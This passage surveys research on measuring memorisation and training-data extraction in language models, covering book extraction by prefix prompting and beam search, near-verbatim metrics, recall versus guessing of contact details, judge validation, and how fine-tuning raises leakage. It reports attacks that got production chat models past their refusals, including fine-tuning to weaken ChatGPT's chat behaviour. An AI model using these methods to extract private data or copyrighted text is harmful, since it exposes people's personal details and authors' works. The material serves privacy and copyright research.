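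For each book, the researchers took a 100-token window at the start, computed q for its second half (the suffix) given its first, then moved ten characters along and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such windows. They overlap because outsiders seldom know how the developer divided the text for training. A suffix counted as extracted if q was at least 0.1%, which over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix. When the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold.

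Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, yielded only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, but coverage was almost complete for George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% for the first Harry Potter book. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for the Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the case against Meta.

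| Model | Book | q ≥ 1% | q ≥ 10% | q ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

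All three models had Books3 in their training data, so a book's presence in the data does not determine whether a model has memorised it. Models probably memorise popular books more, because the web contains many quotations from them and sometimes whole copies. Memorisation also varies between models. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but only 4% to 6% in models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Neither company has disclosed whether it used Books3, so the gap could come from the training data or the training method. Within the Llama family, newer models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size.

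A model may have memorised much of a book even if coverage with 50-token prefixes is low. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. However, long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the extraction threshold at every prefix length the researchers tried.

This procedure can't recover a whole book from scratch, because the prompts already contain at least half of the text. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to recover the first Harry Potter book from a very short prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it generate 50 tokens at a time, feeding its own output back in as the next prompt. They used beam search instead of greedy decoding, so that several promising continuations were kept and extended before one was chosen. The model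 tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading each time. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

The number of attempts needed to extract a text may have legal consequences. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if extracting that work is straightforward. By that standard, much of what a model has memorised might not count as a copy. In their 2026 work on first principles, Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, counting a passage as memorised if it was more probable than any passage in a later book by the same author. Only 12.3% of the book had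 at least a 95% chance of coming out word for word within 100,000 samples per passage. The least probable passages counted as memorised had a probability of about 10⁻²¹ per sample. At a thousand samples a second, drawing enough samples to see such a passage would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that someone could obtain within a realistic number of attempts.

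### Almost exact copies

Requiring an exact match also undercounts memorisation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation from Llama 1 13B matched the novel except that it ended in an ellipsis instead of a full stop. The standard test does not count this as extraction, although any reader would call it a copy.

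The tester can allow for small differences in a single greedy output by counting the fewest token insertions, deletions or replacements that would turn it into the true suffix (the Levenshtein distance) and accepting anything within, say, five. Probabilistic extraction is harder to adapt because the tester has to add up the probabilities of all the acceptable variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has over a trillion variants with at most two replacements. The tester can estimate the total probability by sampling instead of listing the variants, but a reliable estimate for a suffix near the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 samples.

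Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a method that needs less computation. At each step, the search extends the 20 most probable partial continuations with each of their 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the best 20. After the last step, it returns up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities. The tester adds up the probabilities of the continuations within the allowed distance of the true suffix. This sum is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped some acceptable variants. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

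They applied the method to OLMo 2 32B and sequences from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. These are the percentages of sequences extracted:

| | Exact match | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Both changes contribute to a roughly fourfold increase in the measured rate. The rates stayed close to zero on articles written after the model's training, so the looser rule was not simply misclassifying ordinary prose as memorised.

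The gain grew with the size of the model. For Llama 2 and *The Great Gatsby*, allowing small differences added 76 sequences at 7 billion weights and 1,606 at 70 billion. Under the researchers' sampling rule, the model could never have produced 1,289 of those 1,606 word for word. In one passage, the model added a space after a dash, writing "money— that" where the reference text had "money—that". The near-copies of that passage had a combined probability of 0.777, so the model produces one in about three of every four attempts. A tester who accepted only exact matches would have recorded no risk for that passage.

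Accepting approximate matches helps less with short secrets. Tiwari and Suh tested names of people, places and organisations, each four tokens long. Under top-k sampling, at least 85% of the names were no easier to extract with one or two wrong tokens than with none. After a wrong first token, the model has to continue from that mistake, which usually makes the rest of the name less probable. A nearly correct name or phone number may also be useless to the person who wants it.

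Counting edits works for 50 tokens but not for a long output that skips a paragraph or adds one. For such outputs, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, devised near-verbatim recall, which they used to score their attempts to extract whole books from commercial chat models. It is the share of a reference text that appears in the output in long, ordered, almost exact blocks. The tester finds the blocks of words that the two texts have in common, joins blocks separated by small gaps, discards short ones and counts the words that remain:

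near-verbatim recall = words in the retained blocks / words in the reference text

If a model reproduces the first 300 words of a 1,000-word reference text with a few slips, skips the next 300 and then reproduces another 200, the recall is about 50%. Scattered phrases that the texts happen to share do not count towards recall. Extra material in the output does not reduce the score, so an output with high recall may also contain text that was not copied.

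### Reproduction in ordinary use

A prefix test measures what a model can reproduce when the prompt is itself training text. Few users send such prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how often users receive copied text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured both on the same models, calling the first a model's capability and the second its propensity.

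The researchers needed models whose complete training data they could search, and used three. Comma has 7 billion weights and was trained on openly licensed English text from a collection called Common Pile. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text, from a collection called Dynaword, and one-third Common Pile. OLMo 3 32B comes from a different developer and was trained on a much larger collection, Dolma 3, which has about six trillion tokens. The researchers tested DFM Decoder against both of its collections, which made four pairs of model and data.

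Each model wrote 10,000 continuations of up to 256 tokens in each of five settings, and the researchers checked each one against the training data. They did not use an ordinary sentence as a prefix if it occurred in the training data. The last column of this table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

| Setting | What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
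|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Only the marker that starts a document | 1.9% to 41.4% |
| One word | The marker and a common word, such as "The" | 6.5% and 10.9% (Common Pile only) |
| Generic sentence | An everyday sentence by a volunteer writer | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Specific sentence | A sentence from an unseen source similar to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| Prefix | The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |

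To compare an ordinary setting with the prefix test, Barmina and colleagues defined a propensity score:

propensity = f_p / (f_p + f_c)

Here f_p is the amount of reproduction in the ordinary setting, f_c is the amount in the prefix test, and the score is 0 if both are zero. A score of 0.5 means the model reproduces equal amounts in both settings. The researchers mostly measured reproduction with a version of near-verbatim recall that divides by the number of words in the output, not in the reference. This suits short outputs because they can't cover much of a long document. For Comma, the average was 0.035 without a prompt and 0.029 with a prefix, which gives a propensity score of about 0.55.

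Natural sentences elicited far less training text than prefixes did, with propensity scores for near-verbatim recall ranging from 0.017 to 0.201. Sentences similar to the training data produced more long matches than everyday sentences in all four pairs, but still far fewer than prefixes.

By contrast, generation without a prompt reproduced at least as much text as the prefix test in three of the four pairs, although the difference was statistically clear only for OLMo 3, which scored 0.744. The exception was DFM Decoder on Common Pile. Without a prompt, it mostly generated Danish, which could hardly match an English collection. Prompting it with one English word raised its near-verbatim recall to about the level of the prefix test.

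Most of the long matches produced without a prompt were text that exists in many copies. About half of those the researchers inspected from Comma were licences and code, and 72 of 100 from OLMo 3 were coding exercises and code. DFM Decoder produced formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers. Standard software licences are not secret, so most of these matches are not data leakage in the sense that matters for privacy. However, duplication does not explain all of them. When the researchers counted only text that occurred once in the training data, Comma still produced long matches in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt and 5.1% with a prefix.

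The search also found copying that a standard prefix test would have missed, because that test compares each output only with the true continuation of its prompt. After a 50-token prefix, the models produced the true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, but about 9% to 14% contained a long match from somewhere in the training data. Most of the copied text came from documents other than the one the prefix was taken from.

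The propensity score has to be read alongside the rates used to calculate it. A model that reproduces training text in 0.1% of outputs in both settings scores 0.5, and so does one that reproduces it in 10% of outputs in both. A low score can also mean only that the prefix test was very effective at extracting training text. The OLMo 3 result shows that a model can reproduce more training text than the prefix test elicits.

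These settings may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. People rarely send a chatbot an empty message. The everyday sentences are closer to what people type, but the study had no prompts that name a document's title, topic or author. It covered only base models, and the researchers warn against applying the results to models trained further as assistants.

The best evidence on harmless requests to chat models is older. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 harmless prompts for stories, essays, film reviews, tutorials and similar texts. Since the companies had not published their training data, the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text for matches. They measured the share of each answer that consisted of strings of at least 50 characters found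 in that web text, and discounted text that the prompt had supplied.

On average, between 7% (Gemini 1.5) and 15% (Claude 3 Opus) of the text overlapped with the web. Rates were similar in two large collections of real conversations with older models. Explanatory writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles reached 27%. These percentages are not comparable with those of Barmina and colleagues, because 50 characters are only about a quarter to a third as long as 50 tokens. Many of the matching strings were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

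For comparison, the researchers collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training. The median overlap was zero for the human texts in all three categories and as high as 7.5% for the models. The mean for human film reviews was over 7%, mainly because some reviewers had copied others. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 122 were copies of earlier reviews. Memorisation seems to explain part of the models' overlap. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the end of their training as for later ones.

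Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server, and Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Of the longest matches from nine models, six contained code.

The researchers also added an instruction not to reproduce existing text. This cut the average overlap from about 16% to about 6% in Meta's Llama 3.1 models. It fell less in GPT and Claude models, by at least three percentage points. Even with the instruction, models sometimes reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters, so the average overlap on ordinary requests can fall a great deal while the worst cases remain.

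## Telling recall from copying and guessing

A model can output a correct secret because it memorised the secret, copied it from its input, or guessed it. For example, a model that outputs the fictional email address jane.doe@company.com may have memorised it from an old mailing list or copied it from an earlier message in the conversation. It may also have never seen the address and built it from Jane Doe's name and her employer's web domain, since many companies use the pattern first name, dot, surname.

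Whoever receives the address can write to Jane whether the model recalled, copied or guessed it, but the remedies differ. Deleting her emails from the training data prevents recall but not guessing. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) likewise argue that methods for making a trained model forget particular data will largely fail if the output reflects a common pattern.

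Copying is the easiest of these to rule out, because the tester can search the input for the secret and discount any match. Skipping this step can invalidate a test. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the chat version of an open model, to repeat 50-token passages word for word. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages written after its training. A tester who tried only the first group might have reported this copying as a 70% extraction rate.

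### Guesses that look like memorisation

Guessing is harder to rule out, because the prompt may contain only pieces of the secret. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, call these pieces cues and measure them with an overlap score:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and target / length of target

Before comparing the two, they convert both to lower case and remove everything except letters and digits. For phone numbers they keep only the digits. For email addresses they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, ignore endings such as ".com", and average the two scores in proportion to length. This is how the score works for jane.doe@company.com:

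| Prompt | Overlap with "janedoe" | Overlap with "company" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe, Company Ltd, email: | 7/7 | 7/7 | 1.00 |
| The email of Jane Doe is | 7/7 | 2/7 | 0.64 |
| For late invoices, write to | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0.14 |

The researchers then recalculated the hit rate (the share of prompts that produce the exact target) using only prompts with an overlap below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, only the invoice prompt would count.

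They tested three multilingual models, all called mGPT and trained on a public collection of web text. From that collection they took passages in 32 languages that contained a person's name, email address and phone number. In the main test, they gave each model the 100 tokens before the email address or phone number and let it generate up to 15 tokens by greedy decoding.

| Model and target | Hits | Hit rate | Mean overlap, hits | Mean overlap, misses |
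|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion weights, phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion weights, email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion weights, phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 560 million weights, email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 560 million weights, phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The vast majority of hits came from prompts that already contained most of the answer. When the overlap between prompt and answer was below 0.5, the hit rate fell almost to zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or another extension that differed by only one or two digits. Half of the largest model's correct phone numbers were in French, where the data contained many such near-duplicates.

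Prompts that gave only a person's name, or the name and one other contact detail, succeeded even less often. Six versions of this prompt produced 172 correct email addresses from the largest model, a rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. The same prompts produced 12 correct phone numbers, all in Russian, and in every case the digits were also in the email address in the prompt. Eight membership inference methods did little better than chance, with average true-positive rates of 1.3% to 1.7% on the largest model at a 1% false-positive rate.

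The best evidence for guessing comes from 16,826 cases that were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model completed these about as often as it completed the training cases. It could not have memorised the unseen cases, so most of its success on the training cases can also be explained without memorisation.

### Does the result apply more widely?

The comparison with unseen cases is strong evidence that most hits in this study were guesses, but much weaker evidence that language models rarely memorise contact details. The largest mGPT model has 13 billion weights, and larger models usually memorise more. The researchers also repeated part of the study on GPT-J, an English-language model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, using the Enron emails. GPT-J produced 333 correct addresses, and the gap in overlap between hits (0.77) and misses (0.55) was smaller. Each test used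 a single greedy attempt per prompt, which can miss memorised text that sampling would reveal.

Excluding high-overlap prompts also excludes some real recall. If jane.doe@company.com appeared 500 times in the training data, a model might well have memorised it, but a prompt that names Jane and her employer has an overlap of 1 and is excluded. Such a case is no evidence either way about whether the model memorised her address. Even the comparison with unseen cases could miss a little recall. At hit rates near 1%, chance could hide a difference of 0.1 percentage points, or about 50 addresses among the training cases.

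A few hits passed the strict threshold. The largest model produced an email address from Belarusian text with an overlap of 0.00, and phone numbers from English and Swedish text with overlaps of 0.20 and 0.33. The model may have recalled these, but Belarusian is usually written in Cyrillic, so a model could convert a name into Latin letters and build an address that shares no characters with the prompt. Low overlap therefore makes guessing less likely but does not rule it out.

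When Luo and colleagues simply asked for lists of contact details, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. They consider this negligible because the success rates were below 0.3% and many of the outputs were generic, such as addresses beginning "info@". But they don't estimate how many real phone numbers a model would produce by chance, so the 2,074 could include both guessed and recalled numbers.

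Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, estimated chance rates for Enron contact details produced in ten-turn conversations with GPT-J and two Pythia models. For each new phone number a model produced, they calculated how often someone who had the first six digits right would hit a real Enron number by picking the last four at random. The rate was 4.1% to 6.9%, depending on the model, while 20.8% to 40.7% of the models' own numbers were real. For email addresses, they built candidates from pairs of adjacent capitalised words in the conversation, using four common address patterns. Only 2.5% to 3.8% of these were real, compared with 37.2% to 43.3% of the Enron addresses that the models produced.

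The phone result is more convincing, because a name gives no clue to the last four digits of a number. The email guesser is crude, since many pairs of capitalised words are not employees' names, and a model may guess better without remembering anyone's address. In conversations with retrieval, between 23% and 54% of the addresses that Khaderi and colleagues counted as leaks could be built from words in the input or the reply. They do not claim that the rest were all memorised, but their results make it hard to attribute every correct contact detail from these models to simple pattern completion.

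### Decoys and other controls

A tester who suspects guessing can check whether the model produces a decoy as often as the secret. For Jane's address, a suitable decoy is mary.poole@company.com, the address of an invented colleague, tested with a prompt that gives Mary Poole's name and employer in the same way. A decoy such as xq7vt@company.com would be too hard to guess, and would make Jane's address look memorised even if the model had only guessed it.

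Cooper and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal test. The tester chooses unseen passages that match the training passages in source, format and length, and calculates the same score for all of them, such as the probability of producing the suffix. A training passage then receives the value

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (number of unseen passages + 1)

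The tester decides in advance how small p must be. With 5,000 unseen passages and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a passage must score higher than the fifth-highest unseen one. If the unseen passages are comparable, the test will wrongly label at most about one in 1,000 unseen passages as memorised. A passage that doesn't score high enough may still be memorised.

The researchers applied this to OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of ten-token suffixes, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, so chance could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. For 50-token suffixes, the extraction rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. To pass the 0.1% test, a ten-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting false positives, 1.06% of the short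 suffixes and 2.64% of the long ones counted as memorised, although the raw rate was higher for the short ones.

Bad controls can distort the result in either direction. A novel published after the model's training may quote an older poem that the model has memorised, which raises the threshold and hides real memorisation. If the control text is harder to predict than the training text for reasons unrelated to memorisation, the threshold will be too low and the tester will report memorisation that is not there.

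Recall is easier to tell from guessing when the tester can add a canary such as jane.doe.7293@company.com to the training data, because nothing in Jane's name predicts the digits. *Unmasking the Secret Code* suggests that random codes may be reasonable stand-ins for social security numbers or addresses, but warns that it is a bigger leap to assume that models memorise abstract facts about a person in the same way.

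The tester can also remove the cues by asking for the accounts manager's address instead of naming Jane. A correct answer would then be better evidence of recall, but the model might fail even if it has memorised the address, because it may have done so only in connection with her name.

The most direct control is a second model trained without the secret. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a training example x as

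average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

Suppose models trained on Jane's emails produce her address in 30% of attempts, and models trained without them do so in 25%. Most of the first group's success is then guesswork. If the second figure were 0.01%, almost all of that success would be recall.

This definition gives a low score to text with many near-copies, because the other copies remain when one is removed. The low score is useful for ignoring boilerplate but misleading for a phone number that appears on ten web pages. If one page is removed, nine remain, and models trained with or without that page might leak the number, so a privacy tester has to remove every copy.

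Training many models is expensive, so *TRAP* uses two, each trained in the same way on a different half of the data. The second model shows how predictable a detail is to a model that has not seen it. A single pair gives a noisy estimate because the result depends on how the data was split and on randomness in training.

Tiwari and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. They compare the probability of a suffix after its true prefix with its average probability after 5,000 random prefixes from the training data:

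ratio = P(suffix | true prefix) / average P(suffix | random prefix)

A low ratio means that the suffix is common text that the model tends to produce anyway. The name of the special prosecutor Leon Jaworski had a ratio of 3.0, while "Autonomie Club" had one of 3,358. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that a probability threshold alone would label as memorised failed the ratio requirement. The ratio correlated fairly well (0.71) with the results of retraining, but limited resources restricted that check to 50 examples on a small GPT-2 model.

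This method would not detect that the model had guessed Jane's address. Random prefixes seldom mention her, so the ratio would be high whether the model had memorised the address or guessed it from her name. Luo and colleagues' overlap score would flag that guess, but would miss a guessed famous name that shares no letters with the prompt. Well-matched decoys can reveal both kinds of guessing.

### Detectors and their errors

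All these controls depend on a detector that correctly recognises the secret. The tester can use an exact match, a near-verbatim match, a language model as a judge, or a normalised match, which ignores differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation.

Suppose the secret is jane.doe@company.com and the model replies: "I can't give out Jane's address, but invoices go to Jane Doe (company.com) or her brother, jake.doe@company.com."

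| Detector | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No leak | Jane's address is not in the reply |
| Normalised match | Leak | Without spaces and punctuation, "Jane Doe (company.com" becomes "janedoecompanycom", and so does her address |
| Near-verbatim match, up to two edits | Leak | Her brother's address differs by one letter |
| Judge told to count only explicit disclosure | No leak | The reply does not state her address |
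| Judge told to count anything that reveals the address | Leak | Her brother's address shows the pattern |

The two matching rules that report a leak rely on false matches. One joined a name to a website, and the other found a different person's address. Yet a reader could easily work out from the reply how to write to Jane. The tester should set a written rule before the test for whether that counts as a leak. The reply may also have leaked Jake's address, which none of the detectors would detect because they search only for Jane's.

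Exact matching rarely raises false alarms. When Khaderi and colleagues checked 238 items their exact-match detector had flagged, 97.5% were correct. But the detector needs a list of true values. A rule that flagged anything shaped like an email address would have been wrong most of the time in their main experiment, where only 18% to 28% of the new email-shaped strings were real Enron addresses. In Wikipedia text, their search patterns also matched ten-digit book numbers and "folding@home", the name of a computing project.

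Near-verbatim matching is reliable only if the matching blocks are long enough. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a measure that counts every matching run of five words as memorised text. The measure gave a score of 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale* in a control run where GPT-4o had received extra training only on synthetic stories. Some of that could be memorisation from the model's original training, so the run cannot separate recall from chance. A book the model had never seen would have been a better control.

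Judges differ in the errors they make. The judge in *PrivacyBench* (2025) agreed with a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations and sometimes flagged partial disclosures that did not meet the written rule. The judge in *CI-Work* (2026) matched the majority of three annotators in 88% of cases. It rarely raised false alarms but missed some subtle leaks, so the paper treats its leak rates as lower bounds. A direct comparison of the two studies' leak rates would therefore partly reflect differences between their judges.

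### Checking a judge against human labels

To validate a judge, the tester has people label a sample of the same replies under the same written rule. The sample should include enough leaks and enough harmless replies of each kind. *Contextual Candour* (2026) describes a good procedure with a small sample. Its annotators labelled 30 replies, spread across datasets, methods and levels of permission, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which method had produced each reply. The judge agreed with their consensus about leaks on 29 of the 30. With so few replies, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%.

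Raw agreement can also flatter a judge. If 5% of replies contain leaks, a judge that always answers "no leak" is right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In *MuPPET* (2026), a judge checked on 103 samples scored between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on which model had written the replies. Agreement also depends on the unit being scored. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports 95.5% agreement on 157 pieces of protected information but 92.0% on the 50 tasks they came from, where a single leak fails the whole task.

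Human labels can also be unreliable. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), eight annotators labelled ten shared replies under three definitions of disclosure, which covered certain, inferred and stereotype-based information. Pairs of annotators agreed on a single definition in only 57% to 66% of cases. The judges agreed with human labels on the level of disclosure in 82% to 87% of 400 other replies, but each of those labels came from one person. At least two annotators should label each reply and discuss any disagreements.

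Examples can also help the judge. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that judges agreed more with each other, and with the researchers' labels, after seeing human annotations of other replies to the same scenario. Agreement between judges alone is not enough, because they may all make the same mistake.

The tester should report missed leaks and false alarms separately, since their effect depends on how common leaks are. For example, a judge might catch 90% of leaks and wrongly flag 3% of harmless replies. If 2% of replies leak, the measured leak rate will be about 4.7%, and roughly three in five flags will be false. If 40% leak, the measured rate will be about 38%, and only one flag in 20 will be false.

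## How chat training and later fine-tuning change what leaks

A chat model that declines to give Joan Tilley's number may still have it in its weights. Chat training makes an assistant's replies and refusals more probable, but nothing in the process requires the model to lose the number. If someone asks for the number directly, the probability of a leak is

P(leak) = P(the reply attempts an answer) × P(the number is correct, given an attempt)

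Suppose the model attempts an answer in one reply out of 1,000 and gets the number right in 80% of its attempts. A tester who asks 100 times will most likely see only refusals. If later training makes the model attempt an answer in half its replies, the correct number will appear in 40% of them, even though the model has learned nothing new about Joan Tilley.

ChatGPT is the best-known example of this gap. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, seemed to have memorised almost nothing when tested with existing attacks. A new attack made it output training data 150 times as often as in normal use. The researchers recovered over 10,000 training examples for about $200 and confirmed them by searching nine terabytes of web text. The attack did not work on the other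 commercial models they tried. They told OpenAI about it before publishing.

Later work extracted memorised text by changing the model instead of the prompt. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers to weaken ChatGPT's chat behaviour. The fine-tuned model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

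### Reciting a text and answering questions about it

Chat models differ from base models in more than their refusals. Chat users mostly ask questions instead of supplying the opening of a training text, and a model may reveal memorised material in response to one kind of prompt but not the other.

*Physics of Language Models* (2023) used biographies of 100,000 fictional people to separate the two. Each biography had six sentences, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." In a prefix test, the model would continue this sentence from "born on", whereas in a question test it would answer a question about her date of birth. The researchers drew each date at random from 67,200 possibilities, so a correct answer in either test is very unlikely to be a guess.

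For *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* (NeurIPS 2025), researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies that contained personal information, trained them to follow instructions, and then tried to extract the details in several ways. Models that were better at processing knowledge leaked more easily through chat, even when they were smaller, but better verbatim memorisation did not necessarily lead to more leakage. Some kinds of detail were easier to extract than others.

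A prefix score therefore doesn't reliably predict leaks in conversation. A model may be able to continue Anya Forger's biography word for word from the right opening but fail to give her date of birth when asked. Another model may fail every exact-match test and still give the date correctly in a new sentence. A developer who chose the model with the lower prefix score would get the one that leaks more in chat. An average over all kinds of detail could also hide the fact that a model gives out dates of birth but not employers.

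Prefix tests are still useful. Verbatim memorisation and chat leakage may often rise together. The biography study does not rule this out, and it covers only invented people whom the models learned about in fine-tuning. A high prefix score that guessing cannot explain is also good evidence that the data is in the weights, and later training may make that data easier to extract.

### Reinforcement learning on harmless facts

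Fine-tuning can increase leakage even when the training data doesn't include the private data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (August 2026) further trained three chat models on factual questions and found that the models then produced more of the email addresses they had already memorised.

The training used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training set was a public collection of 1,052 short questions, mostly about obscure subjects and none involving an email address. An answer scored 1 if it contained the correct text, 0.1 if it did not, and 0 if it was empty. The model tried each question several times, and the training favoured answers that scored above the average for that question.

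To measure leakage, the researchers took names and email addresses from the Enron emails. They removed every address that fits a common pattern based on the person's name, and sampled 200 of the rest. A targeted probe gave the model a name and asked for the address. An untargeted probe asked the model to list any Enron addresses it knew. The researchers used five wordings and ten attempts, and counted only exact matches. The table shows the results before and after the extra training, with refusals measured on the targeted probe.

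| Model | Weights | Addresses recalled, out of 200 | Real addresses listed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

Fewer refusals can't explain these increases. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often as before but recalled more than twice as many addresses. Qwen3-8B replied without refusing about 19% of the time, up from about 14%, which is far less than the tenfold rise in recalled addresses. Its accuracy on a short general-knowledge test also varied little during training. A developer who checked only ability and refusals before releasing these models would have missed the change.

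Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that the effect grows with model size. In the targeted probe, the number of additional addresses does rise with size (9, 17 and 43), but the smallest model had the largest relative change. In the untargeted probe, the middle model gained the most addresses. Because the models also come from different families with different training data, three are too few to establish a trend.

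To check whether the models were guessing, the researchers invented 100 Enron employees with addresses that do not occur in the emails. No model produced any of these decoys. This does not rule out guessing of real addresses, because the decoys were probably too hard to guess. A typical decoy combined two or three letters of a name with a two-digit number, while a real address that survived the filter could still be partly predictable, such as one that used "bob" for Robert.

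The untargeted probe gives better evidence of recall. On DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of listed addresses that were real stayed at 82%, so the longer list was not due to a higher rate of invented addresses. But the researchers compared the list with all the addresses in the emails, including those that follow an ordinary pattern. The model may therefore have memorised some employees' names and built their addresses from that pattern. Together, the results make greater recall the most likely explanation for most of the increase, but they do not establish it for every address.

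It is less clear how unrelated the training was to the leak. One sample question asks for a named person's birthday, which is personal information, though it comes from Wikipedia. To answer it, the model must go from a name to a detail about that person, as in the targeted probe. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code might have less effect. The reported figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which probably overstates the typical increase a little. All the evidence concerns email addresses from one company.

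### Fine-tuning and recall of books

Fine-tuning can also restore a chat model's ability to recite long texts that it no longer recites. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (ICML 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries back into the original prose. They trained the models on book excerpts of 300 to 500 words, each paired with a GPT-4o summary about half as long. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 other books and generated 100 outputs for each excerpt.

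They scored the outputs with a measure called book memorization coverage:

coverage = words of the book that lie in a matching run of at least five words / words in the book

The researchers first remove any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt. They then count a run if it occurs in any of the outputs and anywhere in the book. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.4%, and its longest matching run was 26 words. After fine-tuning on other books by the same author, the three models averaged 35.2%. Models fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami averaged 48.5% on books by 32 other authors. These two averages come from different groups of test books, so they can't be used to tell which kind of fine-tuning works better.

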